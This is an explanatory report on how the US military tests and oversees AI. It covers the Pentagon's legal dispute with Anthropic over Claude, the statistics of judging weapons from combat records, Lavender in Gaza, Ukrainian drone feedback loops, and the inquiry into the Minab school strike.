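Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The California court later remarked on the contradiction in treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

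Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told its components to remove the company's products within 180 days. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

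The Pentagon used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. It also held that the designation was invalid under the law in that case, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The court stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

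The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference in how the department obtained AI during an active conflict. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness". At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could choose not to buy Claude if it did not suit the department's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

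The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that the person's motive does not matter, so Anthropic could present a risk even with "noble intentions". The majority accepted that the company might have no remote switch, but pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot keep using old ones. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" such changes, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

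Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That risk may also make a supplier hesitate to propose a limit on its model's use after finding a weakness, and testers depend on suppliers for much of what they know about how a model fails.

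The majority's decision still allows suppliers to report faults to testers without attaching conditions. The Pentagon could make this easier by requiring suppliers to disclose known failure modes and promising not to treat disclosure as a refusal to cooperate.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

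Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. Each replacement model has its own pattern of errors, so results from tests of Claude do not carry over. The courts have ruled on which company the Pentagon may exclude and how, but not on whether Claude, or any model that replaces it, is reliable enough to control a weapon.

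### Congress asks for a common framework

In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to assess its AI models more uniformly. It gave the Pentagon until June 2026 to form a team from several of its offices, and gave that team until June 2027 to produce a common framework for assessing models, covering matters such as performance, testing and security. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028.

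A common framework could save time and improve the evidence. If the Army, Navy and Air Force all want the same language model, one team can test its resistance to planted instructions and share the results. Each service would then need to test only its own uses. The framework could also require every report to state the model version, the operating conditions, the number of trials and who conducted them, so that officials could tell whether an earlier result still applied.

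Independent testing could do harm if it produced a single approval for each model. A model that summarises supply reports well may be dangerous when it selects targets, and an official in a hurry might treat approval for summarising reports as permission for selecting targets. Assessors would have to approve a model for a particular task, as the Pentagon's guidance already proposes for autonomous systems.

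The framework's timetable is also much slower than the one in Hegseth's strategy. A company that released a new model every three months would release five between January 2026, when Hegseth set the 30-day target, and the framework's deadline in June 2027. The framework will therefore be little use if it depends on long studies of particular models. The Pentagon could instead keep a bank of withheld test problems for each important task, test every new model on them within the 30 days, and limit the model to low-risk work until people had checked the results. GAO has asked Congress to consider requiring the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations that it has not completed, which is a reason to doubt that a deadline alone will provide the staff for this work.

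## Combat use as evidence, and checks after fielding

American forces relied on AI in a large air campaign against Iran in February 2026, but the Pentagon's common framework for assessing AI models is not due until June 2027. Combat reveals things that testers cannot, but combat records usually make a system look better than it is. Armed forces still tend to treat results from war as the best evidence about a weapon, and manufacturers often advertise equipment as "combat proven".

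### What forces learn only in combat

In war, a system faces the enemy's real decoys and jamming, in the proportions the enemy uses them. Before fielding the drone, the army had to assume that about one vehicle in 100 on the road would be armoured. After a few weeks of flying, it could replace that assumption with a count. Its analysts would also be frightened and short of sleep, conditions that testers can only partly reproduce.

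Combat also exposes faults outside the model, such as outdated target records. On a test range, the list of targets is correct because the testers wrote it. In Iran, American planners reportedly worked from records that still labelled a primary school as a military site. Testing the model on withheld images would not have revealed that error.

### Hits are easier to count than mistakes

After an attack, a unit checks whether it hit the target, because it may need to attack again. It has less reason to find out whether the target was what the analyst thought, and often it can't, because the enemy holds the ground.

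Suppose armed drones make 100 attacks, 80 on enemy vehicles and 20 on civilian ones. If the army confirms nine in ten of the correct attacks but learns of only a quarter of the wrong ones, its records will contain 72 correct attacks and five wrong ones. The drones will appear to be right 94 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 80. A longer war would not correct this, because the army would still miss the same share of mistakes after 10,000 attacks.

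Few strikes get worldwide attention, and even those take months to reconstruct. On 28 February 2026 missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian reports put the death toll at 40 within hours and later at 168, and in April a local prosecutor gave a final figure of 156. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in war, looks for independent sources before it accepts an official's list of names, and at first it could confirm only 152 deaths. By October it had identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children.

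People may also disagree about who caused the damage. The New York Times documented damage to 22 Iranian schools and 17 healthcare institutions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, denied that American munitions played any part in 38 of those 39 cases, all except Minab. In one of the 38, according to Airwars, every source that named an attacker blamed the United States and Israel. Anyone calculating an error rate for the campaign would first have to decide which account of each disputed case to accept.

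### Nothing to compare with

Forces rarely know what would have happened without the system. Suppose a brigade has 100 drones with AI guidance and 100 without. Both kinds hit 80 per cent of their targets in clear weather and 40 per cent in rain, so the guidance makes no difference. If pilots fly 80 of the guided drones and 20 of the ordinary ones in clear weather, and the rest in rain, the guided drones will hit 72 per cent of their targets and the others 48 per cent. The brigade would report a large improvement that came entirely from the weather.

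The brigade could avoid this by randomly choosing which kind of drone a crew takes on each flight. Commanders may dislike withholding a promising weapon from a crew in danger, but when there aren't enough guided drones for everyone, some crews will go without anyway. Drawing lots would have little downside and would give developers a fair comparison.

### What to check once units have the system

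The Department of Defense's guidance for autonomous systems covers testing both before and after acceptance. Richard and colleagues go further and describe the decision to field an AI agent as "a continuing act", because some of the evidence can only come from use. On this view, the army's drone would need six kinds of check.

Logging comes first, because the other checks depend on it. For each alarm, the drone should save the picture, the model's confidence, the software version, the time, the place and the lighting. The brigade's computers should save what the analyst did and how long the analyst took. For software that proposes targets, the log should also include every database record the software used and the date someone last verified it. A drone's log may be lost in a crash, so the drone should transmit a short version in flight, and the army should count flights with no log separately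 instead of leaving them out.

People then check a sample of the drone's outputs, including vehicles that raised no alarm. Random sampling is slow when tanks are scarce, but reviewers can start with the vehicles whose scores came closest to raising an alarm. If the drone misses five tanks among 10,000 vehicles in a week, four of them might be among the 500 highest-scoring vehicles that raised no alarm. One person could check those 500 in a little over eight hours. The fifth might be under a net that causes the drone to give it a very low score, so reviewers still need to check a random sample of the rest.

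The army needs a rule, set in advance, for detecting drift. At the limit of one false alarm per 1,000 other vehicles, the drone produces about ten false alarms a week. Chance alone would push that count to 20 or more in about one week in 290, so a brigade that investigates whenever the count reaches 20 will do so needlessly about once every five or six years. If the true rate doubles, the brigade will notice in about two weeks on average.

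That rule would not detect missed tanks, so the crew could fly the drone over a captured tank each morning. If misses were unrelated, a drone that finds 95 per cent of tanks would miss it three mornings in a row only about one time in 8,000. The brigade should also track how much of the video shows snow, smoke or other conditions outside the drone's operating envelope, which may reveal a problem before the errors do.

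When an update arrives, testers repeat their fixed set of trials. The army can then install the new version on one drone in ten, chosen at random, and fly both versions over the same roads. This provides a comparison that combat usually lacks. Once a change is accepted, Richard and colleagues want testers to set a new baseline, so that later checks compare the system with its current normal behaviour. Edits to a target database can change what the system recommends as much as new software can, and need similar checks. The amount of checking is also growing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon went from one supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight.

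A brigade that finds a fault can limit the drone's use before anyone repairs it. If smoke causes false alarms, analysts can ignore alarms from smoky roads. The commander of an armed drone can shorten its flights, shrink the area it searches or require a second source before an attack. A sensible rule would let any commander tighten these limits but only the approving official loosen them.

Withdrawal is the hardest step, because units come to depend on what they have. The army should decide beforehand what would trigger it, who can order it and what the analysts will use instead, and then practise working without the drone. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Claude, the phase-out allowed up to six months, and Central Command used it in the campaign against Iran, which began the next day. Forces that need months to replace a model would probably also struggle to drop it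 within a day of discovering a dangerous fault.

It is also unclear who would give such an order. Kane and Chaudhry point out that NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, names no office to ensure that AI is reliable and directs no money to that work.

### A sample of names in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the investigation, about two weeks into the war staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct, and the army then approved the system for wide use. One officer described spending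 about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army rejected this description, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The sample is not public. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name, and what else they consulted, could settle much of the disagreement.

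If the officers' account is right, and if staff drew 300 names at random and found 270 correct, the 95 per cent range for the true share of correct names would run from about 87 to 93 per cent. That rules out an error rate near one in 100. If the sample's error rate of 10 per cent applied to all 37,000 names, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. On these figures, anyone who approved the system would have known that it made many mistakes.

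The estimate also applies only to names like those in the sample. Suppose 90 per cent of the 10,000 highest-scoring names are correct. Commanders want more targets, so they lower the required score and add another 10,000 names, of which 60 per cent are correct. Accuracy for the whole list falls to 75 per cent. Nobody would know this from the first sample, so staff would have to draw a new one each time the required score changed.

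The result depends on what the checkers counted as correct. If they looked at the same phone records that the system had used, they could repeat its mistakes. They might also confirm that a man had links to Hamas but not that soldiers could lawfully attack him, since Hamas also employed people in civilian jobs. Even a strike on a correctly identified fighter could kill his family, because the army often attacked people at home, according to the officers who spoke to +972. Checking a sample of names therefore gives no estimate of civilian deaths, which lowered trust more than anything else among the American officers Lushenko surveyed.

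Checking only the names the system selected also can't show how many fighters it missed, or whether analysts working without it would have done better. A stronger check would have two teams judge each name separately, using sources the system had not used and without knowing the name's score. The check would cover names from every range of scores, including some below the cut-off, and would run every few weeks.

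### From the front to the developer and back

Ukraine's forces have enough combat experience with drones to improve the software continuously. A crew flies a mission and saves the video, and people label the vehicles in it. Developers retrain the model, test it on a range and send it to the crew, whose next flights show whether it helped. Russian troops respond with new jamming or camouflage, and the process repeats. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had gathered two million hours of video since 2022 and was receiving footage from more than 15,000 crews.

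The most widely quoted figures on the results come from a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, which found that autonomous navigation had raised the share of attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints, a unit needs about 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven. The software helps most in the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's link. By then the pilot has usually picked the target, so the drone only has to keep it in view and steer towards it.

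Finding a target is much harder than following one. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is compatible with the CSIS figures, since a drone can be good at following a tank that a pilot has pointed out but poor at finding one under branches. A buyer who read only the higher number might expect the drone to do both well. Neither figure appears to come from a trial with a fair comparison group, and pilots may keep the better drones for the missions most likely to succeed.

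The feedback also has a gap. When jamming cuts a drone's video and the drone crashes, developers get no footage of the failure. Suppose 70 of 100 failures come from jamming and leave no useful video, while 30 come from camouflage and leave plenty. Developers who relied on the video would focus on camouflage. They need crews to report every lost drone, even if the crews know only where it was and when the video cut out.

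Ukraine has also rewarded units with points for hits they can confirm on video, and units can exchange the points for equipment. The scheme brings in a lot of footage, but units have much less reason to submit videos of misses or of attacks on the wrong vehicle.

Combat use is probably the best way to improve a cheap drone that attacks vehicles at the front. If 200 crews each fly an update ten times in a week, developers have 2,000 results, more than many test programmes could afford. A mistake often means losing only one inexpensive drone. The method works far less well for long-range strikes on buildings, because each mistake may kill many people and the attacker may not learn of it for months.

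### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

American forces used AI for strikes of that second kind in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

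A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this is not the review time per target. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners can also prepare and review targets before a campaign starts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the common practice of having people look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. To learn how long the reviews took, investigators would need to know when each reviewer opened and closed each target.

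The totals do not measure accuracy either. If one strike in 1,000 had hit the wrong kind of place, 13,000 strikes would have included 13 such mistakes. Minab is one confirmed case, and the best known, but nobody has published a random sample of the other strikes, so it is little help in estimating how many others there were.

### The school at Minab

The basic facts of the Minab strike are well supported. A UN fact-finding mission found that two cruise missiles hit the school, which stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Video shows a Tomahawk missile striking the base the same day, and according to Just Security, the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate Tomahawks. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. As of July, the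 US administration had not directly accepted blame, according to an AP account in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It also found that the forces had acted recklessly (Ynet, 2026, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*). If the missiles went where their crews sent them, the mistake happened earlier, when somebody put the building on the target list.

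Accounts of how the school came to be struck rely mainly on anonymous officials. The fullest is a Bloomberg investigation from September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it, but the headline puts more of the blame on AI than the findings do. Walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, which continued to list the site as military.

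On Hegseth's orders, the Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the school before the strike, though such a review might have caught the error.

AI's role in the strike is much less certain. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike, and retired General David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. It is unclear what Claude contributed to this target, if anything.

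The software could have contributed in at least three ways. Maven might have misread a picture of the school, although Just Security reports that officials thought such an AI error unlikely. It might have passed on a false database entry, as any computer program would. Or it might have let planners produce targets faster than people could check them, even if it worked as designed. Bloomberg's account fits the last two best. The third would be a fault in how commanders used the software, and a test of Maven's accuracy would not have revealed it.

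Sources also disagree about whether the reviewers received a warning. Some staff expected Maven to detect that the intelligence on Minab was old or inconsistent, and Bloomberg's sources said it did not. But three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if one program warned about the age of a record and another failed to detect that the record contradicted newer pictures. Reviewers either relied on the software for a check it wasn't doing or, if they were warned, overrode a check that might have saved the school.

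Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It later added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The change suggests that the check was technically possible, but it does not prove that the earlier version was faulty, because nobody may have asked for such a feature before. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps. A person would review any mismatch.

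An outdated record can cause this kind of disaster without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because target databases did not show the embassy's new location. That makes it harder to blame the Minab strike on AI alone. The software could still be partly to blame, because a force that can produce 1,000 targets in a day can also act on many more outdated records before anyone corrects them.

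The official inquiry still appeared to be unpublished in early December 2026. According to lawmakers cited by KEYT, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Central Command then held on to it. In mid-July, CNN's sources said that leaders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike (Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

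### What an inquiry needs

The reports on Minab mention errors of four kinds, which call for different remedies:

| Kind of error | What investigators would expect to find | What sources report about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The software and the reviewers relied on a false record | The main database listed the school as a military site |
| Model | The software had correct information and still recommended the wrong target | Officials thought an AI misidentification unlikely, but the inquiry is unpublished |
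| Operator | Reviewers had the time and information to catch the mistake but did not | CNN's sources said officials ignored alerts about old intelligence |
| Command | Orders, deadlines or staff cuts made a proper check unlikely | The Pentagon had cut civilian-harm staff, and planners faced a very large first day |

More than one of these can be true, so investigators need to find out how much each mattered. They could start by running the February version of the software on the database as it stood that day. If it recommended the school, they would correct the record and run it again. If the recommendation disappeared, the false record would have been a necessary part of the failure. If the software still recommended the site after its record was corrected to say it was a school, the fault would lie in the model or the rules around it. They would have to repeat each run many times, because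 the software's answers may vary.

The reviewers need a similar test. Investigators could show the original screens to analysts who had not worked on the case. They would remove the names and mix the school in among ordinary targets, because everyone in the field has now heard of Minab. One group would get the time the original reviewers had, and another would get an hour. If only the second group rejected the target, the pace was a large part of the problem, and responsibility would extend to whoever set it. If both groups approved it, the screens probably did not contain enough information. If both rejected it, investigators would want to know what the original reviewers had done differently.

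All of this depends on someone having kept the February versions of Maven and Claude, their settings and a copy of the database. Palantir has changed Maven since the strike, and in September the Pentagon was preparing to move its classified work off Claude. Investigators also need a log of each alert, who received it and who dismissed it, to tell whether CNN's sources or Bloomberg's were closer to the truth.

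They should also look at the other targets from that day. If 50 of them relied on equally old records and reviewers caught 49, Minab was a rare lapse in a check that mostly worked. If reviewers caught none, the check hardly existed, and other wrong targets may remain undiscovered.

Commanders have an interest in blaming a database or a program, while suppliers would rather blame the data or the people. There is also political pressure. According to ProPublica, President Trump said on 7 March, without providing evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. Investigators therefore need the authority to question senior officers and to obtain records from the supplier and the intelligence agencies. The command that approved the target should not decide what investigators may collect or when they publish.
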